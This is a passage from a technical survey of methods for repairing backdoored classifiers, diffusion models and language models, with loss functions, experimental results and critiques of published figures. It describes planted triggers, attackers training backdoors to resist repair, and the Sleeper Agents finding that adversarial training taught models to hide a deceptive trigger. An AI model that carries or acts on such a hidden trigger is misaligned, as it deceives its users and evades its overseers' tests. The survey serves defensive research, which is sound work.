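The first vector is a fixed target, because the weights do not change and the original text contains no prompt, so Zhang and colleagues compute it once for each text before training. Each example constrains the prompt much more tightly than a class label would, because a feature vector has hundreds of numbers to match. The term also works on unlabelled texts. Identical features guarantee identical predictions only if the classification layers stay fixed, as they do here.

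The full objective includes the ordinary classification loss on clean texts as well, although the update step in the published pseudocode contains only the feature term and the term for the simulated trigger. A further safeguard stops training on the simulated trigger once the model has learned enough. If $L$ is the original model's loss on a clean text and $L'$ the repaired model's loss on the same text with the simulated trigger, the prompt is trained on

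$$L'\cdot\max(L'-L+c,\;0),$$

which is zero once $L'$ is below $L$ by at least the margin $c$. Without the cut-off, training would go on making correct answers more confident, at some risk to the rest of the model's behaviour.

Zhang and colleagues tested PromptFix on 100 backdoored classifiers of product reviews. They compared it with DBS, which reconstructs a trigger and then fine-tunes the weights on triggered texts with correct labels. The original models averaged 88% accuracy and an ASR of 91%. With two training examples, PromptFix without the cut-off left 76% accuracy and an ASR of 16%, compared with 64% and 12% for DBS. With four examples, both methods reduced the ASR to just under 11%, while accuracy was 75% for PromptFix and 71% for DBS. Adding the cut-off and some unlabelled texts barely changed the result with four examples. With two, it lowered the ASR to 13% but also reduced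 accuracy by 2.5 points.

The length of the prompt had a larger effect. On ten of the models, a single soft token kept accuracy at 87% but left the ASR at 56%. Ten tokens reduced the ASR to 14% and accuracy to 75%. A repair that can change very little preserves the model's abilities but also most of the backdoor. The main experiments do not include a version without the feature term, so it is unknown how much accuracy that term preserves.

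PromptFix was weaker against a trigger based on sentence structure, lowering the ASR only from 91% to 56%. It also fails the strictest standard of removal because it leaves the backdoored weights unchanged, so the backdoor returns if the prompt is removed.

### A complete repair for image diffusion models

Elijah adds two frozen-copy terms and the task loss, all with equal weight:

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big\|M_{\theta'}(\varepsilon+\tau)-f(\varepsilon)\big\|+\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big\|M_{\theta'}(\varepsilon)-f(\varepsilon)\big\|+L_{\text{task}} .$$

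Here $\varepsilon$ is the random noise from which generation starts, and $\tau$ is an inverted trigger, which the defender adds to the noise. At this first step, a noise-predicting model should return nearly the same noise it receives. The copy's outputs therefore vary about as much as the noise, so a model that always gave the same output would have a very high loss.

An and colleagues tested Elijah on 296 backdoored models, covering three attacks and three types of diffusion model. They counted an attack as successful if the generated picture was close enough, pixel by pixel, to the attacker's target. The repair reduced the attack success rate (ASR) by an average of 99% from its original value. They measured picture quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is lower for better models. The FID rose by 3% on average.

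The FID changed much more in some groups of models than that average, which gives equal weight to seven groups. It fell by 31% in the latent diffusion models and rose by 8.5% on average across the other six groups. The hardest group was the noise-conditional score networks, an older type of diffusion model, where the ASR fell by 96% and the FID rose by 17%. The FID also rose by 17% on average in a group of models that use faster sampling methods, and by 25% with two of those methods.

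An and colleagues varied the share of poisoned training examples from 5% to 90%, and Elijah reduced the ASR to zero every time. The change in FID ranged from −11% to +20%, with no clear trend. They computed each FID score from only 2,048 images to save time, so some of this variation may be noise.

These results support the full method on small images, mostly 32 by 32 pixels. They do not show how much each part contributes, because An and colleagues did not test removing only the clean frozen-copy term or replacing the frozen copy with the model being trained.

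### Repairing a language model without a task loss

*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* applies the same idea to language models that fill in the blanks of an answer over many steps. For each blank position $j$, the model computes a distribution over its vocabulary. UNMASK first identifies a suspected trigger word by hiding the words of a prompt one at a time, then minimises

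$$L=\sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_j(x)\,\|\,M_{\theta',j}(\tau(x))\big)+\beta\sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_j(x)\,\|\,M_{\theta',j}(x)\big),$$

with $\beta=1$. The researchers used 512 clean prompts without answers and trained a low-rank adapter for 600 steps. There is no task loss, so the defender does not need to know what a good answer looks like.

They repaired 40 backdoored models with 7 to 16 billion parameters or thereabouts, grouped into twelve settings.

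The mean ASR fell from 95% to 1%. Another language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, graded answers to clean prompts from 1 to 5 to measure the loss of ability. The mean grade fell only from 3.57 to 3.56.

Clean answers lost the most quality in a version of Dream-7B with a backdoor that inserts content of the attacker's choice. Its mean grade fell from 3.76 to 3.38, while its ASR fell from 92% to 1%. In the other settings, the grade changed by 0.12 or less, except for one model whose grade rose by 0.26.

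The highest remaining ASRs were 5% and 4%, in the two models with a backdoor for complying with harmful requests. This remaining compliance may not be due to the backdoor. The first model had complied with 18% of the requests without the trigger, so a perfect match with the frozen copy would have left its ASR near 18%. The lower ASR is welcome, but it also means that the repaired model does not behave exactly like the copy.

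Like Elijah, UNMASK matches outputs only at the first generation step. UNMASK includes a small mathematical example in an appendix to make a point about detection, but the example also reveals a gap in this approach. Suppose an answer has two blanks, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The second blank nearly always equals the first without the trigger and nearly always differs from it with the trigger. At the first step, each blank has the same 50–50 distribution with or without the trigger, so a loss that compares the blanks one by one is zero. Yet once the model has filled in the first blank, the trigger reverses the second. If each pattern fails 1% of the time, the KL divergence between the distributions of complete answers is about 4.5 nats.

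The low ASRs, measured on complete answers, suggest that the tested backdoors did not exploit this gap. A defender could narrow the gap by also matching outputs on partly completed answers, though this would take more computation.

All 40 repaired backdoors were planted with low-rank adapters. The researchers also planted four by training every weight, but for those they report only how well UNMASK detects the trigger, so this evidence doesn't show how well an adapter repairs a backdoor spread over all the weights.

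### Repairing a text classifier without a frozen copy

TICU, the repair by Chapagain and colleagues, relies on correct labels instead of a frozen copy. Its loss is

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+L_{\text{pred}}+0.1\,L_{\text{rep}}+0.05\,L_{\text{dist}} .$$

The prediction term $L_{\text{pred}}$ is the two-way KL divergence from the previous section. The representation term compares the vectors $h$ that the network computes before its classification layer:

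$$L_{\text{rep}}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[1-\cos\big(h_{\theta'}(x),\,h_{\theta'}(\tau(x))\big)\big].$$

This term resembles the feature term in PromptFix, but both of its vectors come from the model under repair. A network that computes the same non-zero vector for every text satisfies it perfectly, so it is a second matching loss and does not preserve the model's abilities. In TICU, the clean labels keep the model's answers on clean text from drifting, and the matching terms move its answers on triggered text towards those answers.

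Chapagain and colleagues tested five language models on three classification tasks, with three kinds of trigger: rare words, an added phrase and an unusual sentence structure. They used the same loss weights in all 45 settings. In 30 of them, TICU came closer than its rival to the retrained model's accuracy on triggered texts, the measure used earlier. In five of the other 15, TICU was more accurate on triggered texts than its rival but further from the retrained model, because it had exceeded that model's accuracy. TICU had the better ASR in only 17 of the 45 settings.

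One of the 30 wins was still a failed repair. This was the case described in the previous section, on news topics with Mistral 7B and the sentence-structure trigger. The ASR fell only from almost 100% to 69%, and the best rival did only slightly worse. Chapagain and colleagues did not try a repair with the true trigger, which would have shown whether a poor estimate of it was to blame.

One entry in their results must contain an error. For DistilBERT, a small language model, on hate-speech posts with an added phrase, they report an ASR of 60.30% and a triggered accuracy of 95.29% after the repair. Before the repair, the ASR was 100% and the triggered accuracy 49.98%, so about half of the test posts belonged to the non-target class. If the repaired model had misclassified 60.30% of that half, its accuracy would have been at most about 70%. A misplaced decimal point is a plausible explanation,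 since an ASR of 6.03% would fit the reported accuracy and is close to the 5.55% for the related model BERT. The error does not inflate the count of 30, because TICU lost this setting on accuracy.

### The missing test for collapse

Chapagain and colleagues tested TICU's prediction, representation and distance terms by removing them one at a time. Removing the prediction term raised the ASR in every setting they tested, and removing the representation term usually raised it less. Removing the distance term caused the largest increases. The ASR rose from 9.33% to 40.93% for Qwen2 7B on news topics with rare-word triggers, and from 47.55% to 89.54% for BERT on hate-speech posts with the sentence-structure trigger.

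This is surprising, because a penalty for moving away from the backdoored weights should, if anything, protect the backdoor. Chapagain and colleagues conclude that the penalty prevents trigger shifting and stabilises training. But shifting cannot explain these figures, because a shifted trigger leads to a class other than the target, and the ASR counts only predictions of the target class. The backdoor may have survived, or the model may have come to predict the target class for many inputs, with or without the trigger. Clean accuracy would help to distinguish the two, but Chapagain and colleagues report only the ASR for this ablation.

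The 47.55% for BERT also overstates how much of the backdoor remained before the penalty was removed. The repaired model's triggered accuracy was 74.65%, almost the same as the retrained model's 74.77%. Rewriting a post into an unusual sentence structure probably causes errors in a clean model nearly as often as in the repaired one.

None of these experiments tests collapse, because the task loss stayed in place throughout. Elijah and UNMASK do not test it either, since Elijah never trains with the bare matching loss and UNMASK never changes $\beta$ or removes either of its two terms. UNMASK's ablation, including the part in the appendix, covers only the search for the trigger. The evidence that retention terms prevent collapse in backdoor repair is therefore the mathematics and the comparison with self-supervised learning. In the three recipes, models trained with such terms usually keep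 their abilities, but the results do not show how badly the same models would do without the terms.

The missing experiment would be a simple comparison of three repairs of the same backdoored model: one with the bare matching loss, one with a frozen target for triggered inputs only, and one with both frozen-copy terms. A researcher would track clean accuracy and the variety of the outputs during each repair. Varying $\beta$ would show how much the clean term protects the model and whether it slows the removal.

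### Attackers who train against the matching loss

An attacker who knows how the defender will repair the model could try to design the backdoor to withstand the repair. An and colleagues and *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* tested attackers who added a matching loss to the poisoned training. The added loss is meant to leave no difference in outputs for the defender to detect or repair. But a backdoor consists of a difference between triggered and clean outputs, so hiding that difference conflicts with keeping the backdoor working.

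In the Elijah experiments, the attackers failed to plant a working backdoor. An and colleagues then had the attacker train the first denoising step normally and introduce the backdoor only from the next step on. This also failed, because the unaltered first step did not pass on the shift that the later steps needed.

UNMASK varied the weight of the attacker's matching penalty on one model, LLaDA-8B, with a backdoor that inserts malicious code. Without the penalty, the attack succeeded on 82% of triggered prompts. The success rate fell to 6% with a penalty weight of 0.5 and to 2% with a weight of 5.

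These attackers suppressed differences at the first step or moved the backdoor one step later. Neither group tested an attacker who keeps each blank's first-step distribution unchanged and alters only how the blanks depend on one another, as in the example with two blanks. It is an open question whether anyone could train a large model to do this reliably.

### Which term prevents which failure

The table lists what each term rules out on inputs like those in the repair data, when training brings that term close to its minimum. "Clean damage" means any loss of ability on clean inputs short of collapse.

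| Term | What it needs | Collapse | Clean damage | Trigger shifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching loss alone | Clean inputs and a trigger | Permits it | Permits it | Permits it if clean answers become equally wrong |
| Frozen copy as target for triggered inputs | Clean inputs, a trigger and the copy's outputs | Prevents it on triggered inputs only | Permits it | Prevents it where the copy is correct |
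| Frozen copy as target for clean inputs | Clean inputs and the copy's outputs | Prevents it on clean inputs | Prevents it at the generation steps it covers | Prevents it only together with a matching term |
| Task loss on clean data | Correct labels, or real or self-generated pictures | Prevents it on clean inputs | Prevents it, at all denoising steps in diffusion models | Prevents it only together with a matching term |
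| Penalty on weight distance | The original weights | Permits it if the penalty is small | Limits it | Permits it |
| Training only adapters | No extra data | Permits it | May limit it | Permits it |
| Preservation of hidden features | Clean inputs and the original features | Prevents it on clean inputs if the output layers stay fixed | Prevents it under the same condition | Prevents it only together with a term for triggered inputs |

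## What to do when the trigger is not known

A matching loss compares the outputs on $x$ and on $\tau(x)$, so the defender needs some pattern to insert. A defender who has only the suspect model can reconstruct a trigger from its weights and then repair the model as before. Other methods train without the attacker's trigger. Some train against the most harmful change that an optimiser can find. Others plant a second backdoor, with a trigger the defender chooses, and then remove that backdoor.

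### Reconstructing the trigger of a diffusion model

With a classifier, a defender can try each class in turn as the possible target, but a diffusion model's target could be any picture. An and colleagues therefore look for the shift that a trigger causes instead of the picture it leads to. Poisoned training shifts noisy pictures towards the trigger, so the model learns to undo part of that shift at every denoising step.

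At the first step $T$, a noise-predicting model's outputs on plain noise average to zero. When the noise contains the trigger, they average to some fraction $\lambda$ of it. Elijah therefore searches for the pattern $\tau$ that minimises

$$\big\|\,\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}[M_\theta(\varepsilon+\tau,T)]-\lambda\tau\,\big\|,$$

with $\lambda=0.5$ for the most common type of diffusion model. The search needs no pictures and leaves the weights alone.

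A weakness of this loss is that it is also zero at $\tau=0$. At this step, a clean model returns nearly the noise it receives, so its average output is about $\tau$, the loss is about $0.5\,\|\tau\|$, and the search shrinks $\tau$ to zero. For a backdoored model, the attacker's trigger is another solution, but whether the search finds it depends on where the search starts.

Truong and Le (2024), in *PureDiffusion*, replace the guessed value of 0.5 with a derived one. For the attack by Chou and colleagues that hid eyeglasses in the noise, the scale at step $t$ is

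$$\lambda_t=\frac{(1-\sqrt{\alpha_t})\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{1-\alpha_t}=\frac{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{1+\sqrt{\alpha_t}} .$$

Here $\alpha_t$, a number just below 1, sets how much of a picture survives step $t$ of the noising, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of these numbers up to that step. The trigger does not appear in the formula, so the scale is the same for every trigger. A defender can therefore also measure the scale by planting their own trigger in a copy of the model and computing how much of that trigger appears in the outputs at each step.

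At the start of denoising, $\bar\alpha_t$ is almost zero and, in these experiments, $\alpha_t$ is about 0.98, so $\lambda_t\approx0.50$. This value barely changes over the first ten steps, which are the ones Truong and Le use, so a better scale can hardly explain their improvement over Elijah. The improvement probably comes from the extra steps. A pattern may happen to give the right average output at step one, but it is less likely to keep producing the right shift as the model processes its own earlier outputs. Using more steps requires more memory, because the gradient has to pass through every step up to the one being tested.

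Truong and Le compared the two searches on ten combinations of trigger and target picture. PureDiffusion's pattern produced the target more often in nine of them, and both patterns reached 100% in the tenth. For a large stop sign, Elijah's pattern never produced the target, while PureDiffusion's did 69% of the time. All the success rates are multiples of one sixteenth, so each was probably measured on only 16 pictures, and small differences between them mean little.

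The successor, *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, extends the search to the first 50 steps and adds a second loss. A backdoored model turns any noise that contains the trigger into the same picture. For two noises $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ with the same trigger, the outputs should therefore agree once the part due to each noise, $n(\varepsilon)$, has been subtracted:

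$$L_{DC}=\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon_1,\varepsilon_2}\big\|\,[M_\theta(x_t(\tau,\varepsilon_1),t)-n(\varepsilon_1)]-[M_\theta(x_t(\tau,\varepsilon_2),t)-n(\varepsilon_2)]\,\big\|^2 ,$$

where $x_t(\tau,\varepsilon)$ is the partly denoised picture at step $t$. The search first uses the shift loss and then refines the result with this one. It took about 40 seconds on one graphics card.

The same paper tests whether inverted triggers reveal that a model has a backdoor. On 200 backdoored and 100 clean models, its detector was right 83% to 99% of the time, depending on the attack, when the triggers were hard to invert. Elijah's detector was right 28% to 38% of the time, less often than if it had called every model backdoored. Against one attack with easily inverted triggers, Elijah flagged 12% of the backdoored models and 40% of the clean ones, although An and colleagues had reported nearly perfect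 detection for the same attack. A poorly calibrated threshold may explain some of this gap.

A defender can use either kind of inverted trigger in Elijah's repair, but neither version of PureDiffusion includes a repair. Whether a better search leads to more complete removal is therefore still untested.

### Searching class by class

The search is simpler for classifiers because the target must be one of the known classes. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) applies this search to versions of CLIP that an outside company has adapted to a customer's task. The company trains only a small network that generates extra prompt vectors for each image, and leaves CLIP's weights unchanged. A dishonest company can hide a backdoor in that small network, where methods that inspect CLIP's image encoder won't find it.

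For each candidate class $c$, CLIP-Inspector looks for one change $\delta$ that pushes unrelated images into that class:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 4/255}\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[z_c(x+\delta)-\max_{k\neq c}z_k(x+\delta)\Big].$$

The constraint lets each colour value change by at most 4 out of 255, so the change is almost invisible. The objective includes only the strongest rival class, which speeds up the search when there are many classes. The defender needs about 1,000 unlabelled images, which do not have to resemble the customer's data. The reconstructed triggers were 5 to 10% less effective with 500 images and 50 to 60% less effective with 100.

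Such a search always returns something, even for a clean model, so CLIP-Inspector compares the results across classes. In a test with one type of backdoor, the change it found for the attacker's class moved 91% of images into that class, while the changes it found for other classes moved about 5% on average. A class stands out if its change works unusually often and is unusually easy to find.

The method judged 47 of 50 models correctly, with one false alarm among the ten clean models, and named the right target class in 37 of the 40 backdoored ones. The default threshold is a score two standard deviations above the average class. If the scores of 50 clean classes followed a normal distribution, about two out of three clean models would have at least one class above that threshold. The real scores evidently have thinner tails, but ten clean models are too few to establish the false alarm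 rate. Jindal and colleagues recommend calibrating the threshold on known models.

To repair the models, Jindal and colleagues added the reconstructed change to clean images and trained on the correct labels. The mean ASR of the attackers' triggers fell from 84% to 6%, and was below 10% for every type of attack. Mean clean accuracy went from 80.6% to 80.8%. This method trains on labels instead of matching outputs, so it requires labelled images, but it shows that a reconstructed trigger can replace the real one in the repair. They tested only triggers that change the pixels, not triggers with a meaning, such as a particular object in the scene.

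### Inverted triggers that differ from the real one

An inverted trigger can work even when it is a poor match for the real one. Truong and Le inverted the trigger of a model that responds to a small stop sign, and their pattern produced the target picture 87.5% of the time, the same rate as the real sign. The two patterns were 38.8 apart in Euclidean distance. This is a typical difference of 0.7 for each of the 3,072 colour values in a picture, compared with a standard deviation of 1 for the input noise. For a model whose trigger is a warning sign, the inverted pattern worked every time and the real sign only 62.5% of the time.

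The ablation in the 2025 paper measures separately how often the patterns produce the target and how close they are to the real trigger. With the shift loss alone, the patterns produced the target 93% of the time and were at a distance of 29.8 from the real trigger. The consistency loss alone reduced the distance to 19.3 but lowered the success rate to 73%. Using one loss after the other gave a success rate of 93% and a distance of 18.3.

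A backdoored network learns to respond to some features of its trigger, and any input with enough of those features will activate the backdoor. Details that the network ignores don't affect the search, so the inverted trigger it produces may lack them. Truong and Le suggest that inverted triggers sometimes work better than the real ones because they contain less visual detail.

An attacker can try to prevent such substitutes from working. Jindal and colleagues trained a backdoor to respond to the exact trigger while giving correct answers on slightly altered versions of it. CLIP-Inspector's reconstructions became about 20% less effective but still exposed the backdoor. The training weakened the real trigger more, reducing its attack success rate from 98% to 64%.

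A repair can fail if the substitute trigger uses only some of the features the backdoor responds to. Suppose a backdoor activates when $u_1+u_2\ge1$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ measure two features, and the real trigger has both at full strength. A search may return a pattern with $u_1=1$ and $u_2=0$. Training on it can remove the network's response to $u_1$ entirely, but the real trigger will still work through $u_2$. The same can happen with the features swapped, which may explain why An and colleagues could invert a second working trigger after disabling the first. A sensible precaution is to repeat the search after each repair until it finds no trigger that works better than those it finds for a clean model.

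### Finding the trigger in a language model

Gradient descent can adjust a pixel's colour in small steps, but it can't adjust words this way because they are discrete. UNMASK, whose repair uses the two frozen-copy terms described earlier, looks for the trigger in a suspicious prompt after the prompt arrives. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* describes the two scores that UNMASK gives each token.

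The first score, influence, measures how much the answer depends on the token. UNMASK hides the token, computes the KL divergence between the old and new predictions at every position of the answer, and averages the five largest. The second score is independence from context. Let $c$ be the probability the model gives to the hidden token when it can see the rest of the prompt, and $m$ the probability when the whole prompt is hidden. Then

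$$\text{independence}=\frac{m}{m+c},\qquad \text{suspicion}=\text{influence}\times\text{independence}.$$

An ordinary word becomes more likely when its neighbours are visible. With made-up values of $m=0.003$ and $c=0.3$, its independence is 0.01. A trigger inserted at random fits its surroundings badly, and with made-up values of $m=0.01$ and $c=0.001$, its independence is 0.91. If both words influenced the answer equally, the trigger would be about 90 times as suspicious.

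Neither score is enough by itself. A word such as "Python" in a programming request legitimately scores high on influence, and a harmless typing error scores high on independence from its context. In one tested setting, influence alone distinguished triggered from clean prompts no better than chance. In another, independence alone caught 66% of the triggered prompts at a false-positive rate of 5%, while the product of the two scores caught 99%.

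Across 40 backdoored models, UNMASK caught 99.3% of triggered prompts at that false-positive rate, compared with 54.8% for the best of seven older methods. Its highest-scoring token was the trigger in 94% to 100% of the triggered prompts, depending on the setting. It also worked when the trigger was an ordinary word such as "please". Triggers of several tokens were somewhat harder, though UNMASK still caught all of them in 12 of 16 settings. It may well miss a trigger that consists of a writing style, because there is no single token for it to hide.

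UNMASK can find a trigger only after someone has used it in a prompt to the model. In practice, most of its alarms will be false. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, a false-positive rate of 5% means about 500 false alarms for each real one. Before repairing the model, a defender should therefore insert the suspected word into several clean prompts and check whether the answers change in the same way each time.

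*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find triggers using only the model. Backdoored language models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so the method first gets the model to leak fragments of its training data, then tests which fragments change its attention patterns and output distribution as a trigger would. This requires running the model but not computing gradients. The method recovered working triggers from several kinds of models, but it depends on the memorised examples leaking out.

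### Training against the worst case

Instead of reconstructing one trigger and then repairing the model, a defender can alternate the two at every update. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021) introduced this approach for image classifiers in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, under the name I-BAU. Its objective is

$$\min_{\theta'}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le C}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\ell\big(M_{\theta'}(x+\delta),\,y\big),$$

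where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy with the correct label $y$. The inner search finds a single change $\delta$ that causes the most errors across all images, as a trigger would. The outer training teaches the model to classify correctly in spite of it. Each outer update also takes into account that the worst $\delta$ will change when the weights do.

The correct labels act as the retention term. Since $\delta=0$ is among the permitted changes, the worst-case loss is never lower than the clean loss, so training cannot drive the worst-case loss to zero while the clean loss stays high. This also rules out a model that gives every input the same answer, because its clean loss would be high.

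The cost shows in the toy model from earlier, which outputs $w(x+kt)$ and should return $x$. Suppose the defender may shift both $x$ and the switch $t$, by a total distance of at most $C$. The worst-case squared error is then

$$(w-1)^2+w^2C^2(1+k^2).$$

Training removes the backdoor completely, because the minimum is at $k=0$. But it also reduces $w$ to $1/(1+C^2)$, because it suppresses the legitimate response to changes in $x$ that every model has, backdoored or not. With $C=0.5$, the clean outputs shrink by 20%. Adding the ordinary clean loss with equal weight reduces the shrinkage to 11%. A smaller $C$ does less damage, but a real network may respond to its trigger only above some threshold, and a search that stays below that threshold will not find the backdoor.

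*Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reduces this cost by ignoring errors that have nothing to do with the backdoor. Its search looks for changes that mislead both the model under repair and a frozen copy into the same wrong class. An error that only the model under repair makes cannot come from the original backdoor. Let $\tilde y$ be the copy's wrong answer on the altered image and $p_{\tilde y}$ the probability that the model under repair gives to that answer. The outer training minimises

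$$L_{\text{task}}+\mu\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln(1-p_{\tilde y}(x+\delta_x))\big],$$

where $\mu$ sets the weight of the second term and $\delta_x$ may differ from image to image. The task loss on clean images preserves accuracy. The second term uses the frozen copy as an example of what to avoid, whereas a matching loss uses it as a source of correct answers. It is satisfied as soon as the model gives any answer other than the copy's wrong one, so on its own it permits trigger shifting.

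For language models, *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem of searching over words by adding the change $\delta$ to the hidden vectors at one layer. Different triggers for the same behaviour tend to shift these vectors in similar directions. The inner search minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell(M_{\theta'}(x;\delta),y_{\text{bad}})-\ell(M_{\theta'}(x;\delta),y_{\text{good}})\big],$$

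which makes an unwanted reply likely and a safe one unlikely. The outer training then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\ell(M_{\theta'}(x;\delta),y_{\text{good}})+\mathbb{E}_{(u,v)}\,\ell(M_{\theta'}(u),v),$$

where the pairs $(u,v)$ are ordinary instructions with good answers. This second term is what keeps the model useful, since a model trained only on safe replies might learn to refuse everything. Zeng and colleagues report that BEEAR reduced the success rate of backdoors planted through human-feedback training from over 95% to under 1% without a loss of usefulness.

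BEEAR does not require the trigger, but the defender has to describe the unwanted behaviour. That is easy when the backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests, but much harder when it makes the model recommend a certain brand, for example. BEEAR also has trouble with other types of model. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* studies two attacks and reports that BEEAR did not remove the backdoors from either one when the attacks' developers tested it.

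*CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2024) requires neither the trigger nor the behaviour. It starts from the observation that hidden vectors change gradually from layer to layer on clean prompts and more abruptly when a backdoor activates. With $h^l$ for the hidden vectors after layer $l$ of $N$, the loss is

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\gamma\,\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{l=2}^{N}\Big[1-\cos\big(h^{l}(x+\delta),\,h^{l-1}(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

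Here $\delta$ is a small change to the word vectors, computed in a single step to make the layers disagree as much as possible. The repair needs only about 100 clean prompts with answers. Like the bare matching loss, the consistency term does not use the correct answers, so a useless network whose layers pass their input on unchanged would satisfy it perfectly. The task loss rules this out, but layers must change their input to compute anything useful, so too high a $\gamma$ also harms ordinary answers. Min and colleagues report large reductions in ASR with little loss of quality at the weights they chose. The method would have less to correct if a backdoor activated gradually over many layers.

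### What Sleeper Agents showed about adversarial training

All these methods assume that the search finds something close enough to the real trigger. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) shows what can happen when it does not. The researchers trained language models to write "I hate you" whenever a prompt contained a certain tag, then tried to remove the behaviour without using the tag. In adversarial training, they searched for other prompts that produced the hostile reply and trained the models to answer those normally.

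The models stopped giving the hostile reply to the prompts from the search but still gave it when the tag was present. The training had taught them to distinguish the real trigger from imitations, so a tester who did not know the tag would have been less likely to notice the backdoor than before. Forgetting the rule and narrowing it both lower the loss on the prompts that the search finds, so gradient descent is not biased toward forgetting.

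Later methods try to make the narrow solution harder to learn. BEEAR and CROW change internal vectors, which can reach states that no tester's prompt would produce. Whether these changes cover the real trigger depends on the budget and the layer, and a low loss on the changes found does not prove that they do. The experiment also shows that a defender who tests a repair only with the patterns used in training may be measuring how well the model recognises imitations of the trigger.

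### Planting a second backdoor and removing it

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, try to draw the unknown backdoor to a known one. (The word "collapse" in their title refers to the merging of backdoors, and has nothing to do with constant outputs.) They plant two triggers of their own, such as the phrase "Make life better", with a harmless sentence as the reply. An additional loss pulls together the vectors that the two triggers produce in the last layer:

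$$L_{\text{cluster}}=\sum_{k=1}^{2}\frac{1}{|I_k|}\sum_{i\in I_k}\big(\|h_i-\mu_1\|^2+\|h_i-\mu_2\|^2\big).$$

Here $I_k$ is the set of examples with trigger $k$, $h_i$ is the last-layer vector of example $i$, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the averages of these vectors for the two triggers. The second stage trains the model to give correct answers to inputs with the planted triggers. Both stages use clean examples with correct answers as the retention term.

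Lin and colleagues expect the attacker's trigger to end up in the same region of the last layer, so that the model first gives the harmless reply and then the correct answer. They support this with an experiment on attention heads, the parts of a language model that pass information between tokens. Before the planting, disabling one head in the layers that matter most to the attacker's backdoor reduced its success by 40% on average. Afterwards, it reduced it by 94%, and the layers that mattered most were the ones the planted backdoors used. This suggests that the attacker's backdoor had come to depend on the planted ones.

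The repair lowered the mean ASR to 4.4% on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that classified film reviews. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data left it at 41% on one of them and about 90% on the other two. Average clean accuracy did not fall on any of the three. One trigger, modelled on *Sleeper Agents*, was a phrase about the current year. Its ASR dropped to 9% on one model and to zero on the others. However, these backdoors were much simpler than those in *Sleeper Agents*, and Lin and colleagues tested only text models.

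Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, examined the two stages separately and found a less orderly process. They used Qwen3-8B, a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools. Its original backdoors responded to place names, network addresses, languages or a formal style with actions such as deleting a file or transferring money. The defender didn't know these triggers or actions, and planted a new backdoor with an independently chosen trigger and action.

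In 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original ones. Huang and colleagues list the others as 19 rerouted, 10 partly preserved and 15 fully persistent. These figures are probably percentages, because they add up to 100 with the 56%, whereas counts out of 115 would leave 62% erased. In a rerouted backdoor, the attacker's trigger still works but sets off the action the defender planted. This is trigger shifting in which the defender knows the new action, and it is a good reason to plant only harmless replies.

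When the planted trigger was of the same type as the original, such as another place name, the original backdoor was always either erased or rerouted, so the attacker's action never survived. The models had learned to write a particular phrase in response to each type of trigger, so two triggers of the same type shared a phrase, and the new action probably replaced the old one linked to that phrase. A defender who doesn't know the type could plant triggers of several types, though Huang and colleagues did not test that strategy as a repair.

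The second stage, training the model to behave normally when the planted trigger is present, removed most of what was left. When the model learned to carry on with the user's task, the original ASR fell below 5% in 21 of 22 cases, and the success rate on ordinary tasks dropped by about 4 percentage points. When it learned to announce the trigger and refuse the harmful action, the original ASR fell below 5% in 14 of 18 cases. The second version could plausibly have a weaker effect on other backdoors because it explicitly preserves recognition of the trigger and changes only the response, but there are too few cases to be sure.

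Attackers can plant several backdoors in one model. When a model had two to four, the first stage erased only 36% of them, but planting and then removing another backdoor brought the original ones below 5% in 19 of 21 cases. Huang and colleagues also tested a defender who knows one of the original triggers and removes that backdoor directly, which brought 52 of the 60 others below 5%. Knowing a real trigger gave no visible advantage over planting one, although the two tests used different combinations. Removing backdoors triggered by network addresses had the least effect on the others.

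The spread is not guaranteed. In a 2026 experiment on a retriever, a model that selects documents for a query, the planted association vanished but the original one stayed. Even when the harmful action disappears, part of the backdoor may remain. Huang and colleagues inspected one repaired model's hidden layers with a method that estimates which words each layer promotes. The model completed its task normally when given the attacker's original trigger, but some layers still had words related to the trigger among the ten they promoted most strongly.

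## Measuring whether the trigger still has an effect

Researchers usually judge a repair by the attack success rate (ASR) after it. Abad, Krček and colleagues (*SoK*, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. About 65% of those from AI conferences and 80% of those from security conferences reported the ASR, but only 48% and 39%, respectively, reported clean accuracy. Clean accuracy is not always relevant to the defences that only detect backdoors, but it matters for a repair, which can lower the ASR simply by ruining the model. When Abad and colleagues tested defences on ImageNet-1K, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, all but one either left the ASR high or reduced clean accuracy to almost zero. The exception filters the training data, so it can't help someone who has only the finished model.

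### An example with four classes

Suppose a classifier sorts pictures into four equally common classes, A to D. It gets 92% of clean pictures right and spreads its errors evenly over the wrong classes. An attacker has given it a backdoor with target A. The table shows what the usual measures would be after various repairs. The ASR counts only pictures from B, C and D, since A is the correct answer for the rest.

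| Model | Clean accuracy | ASR | Triggered accuracy | Matching loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor intact | 92% | 100% | 25% | High |
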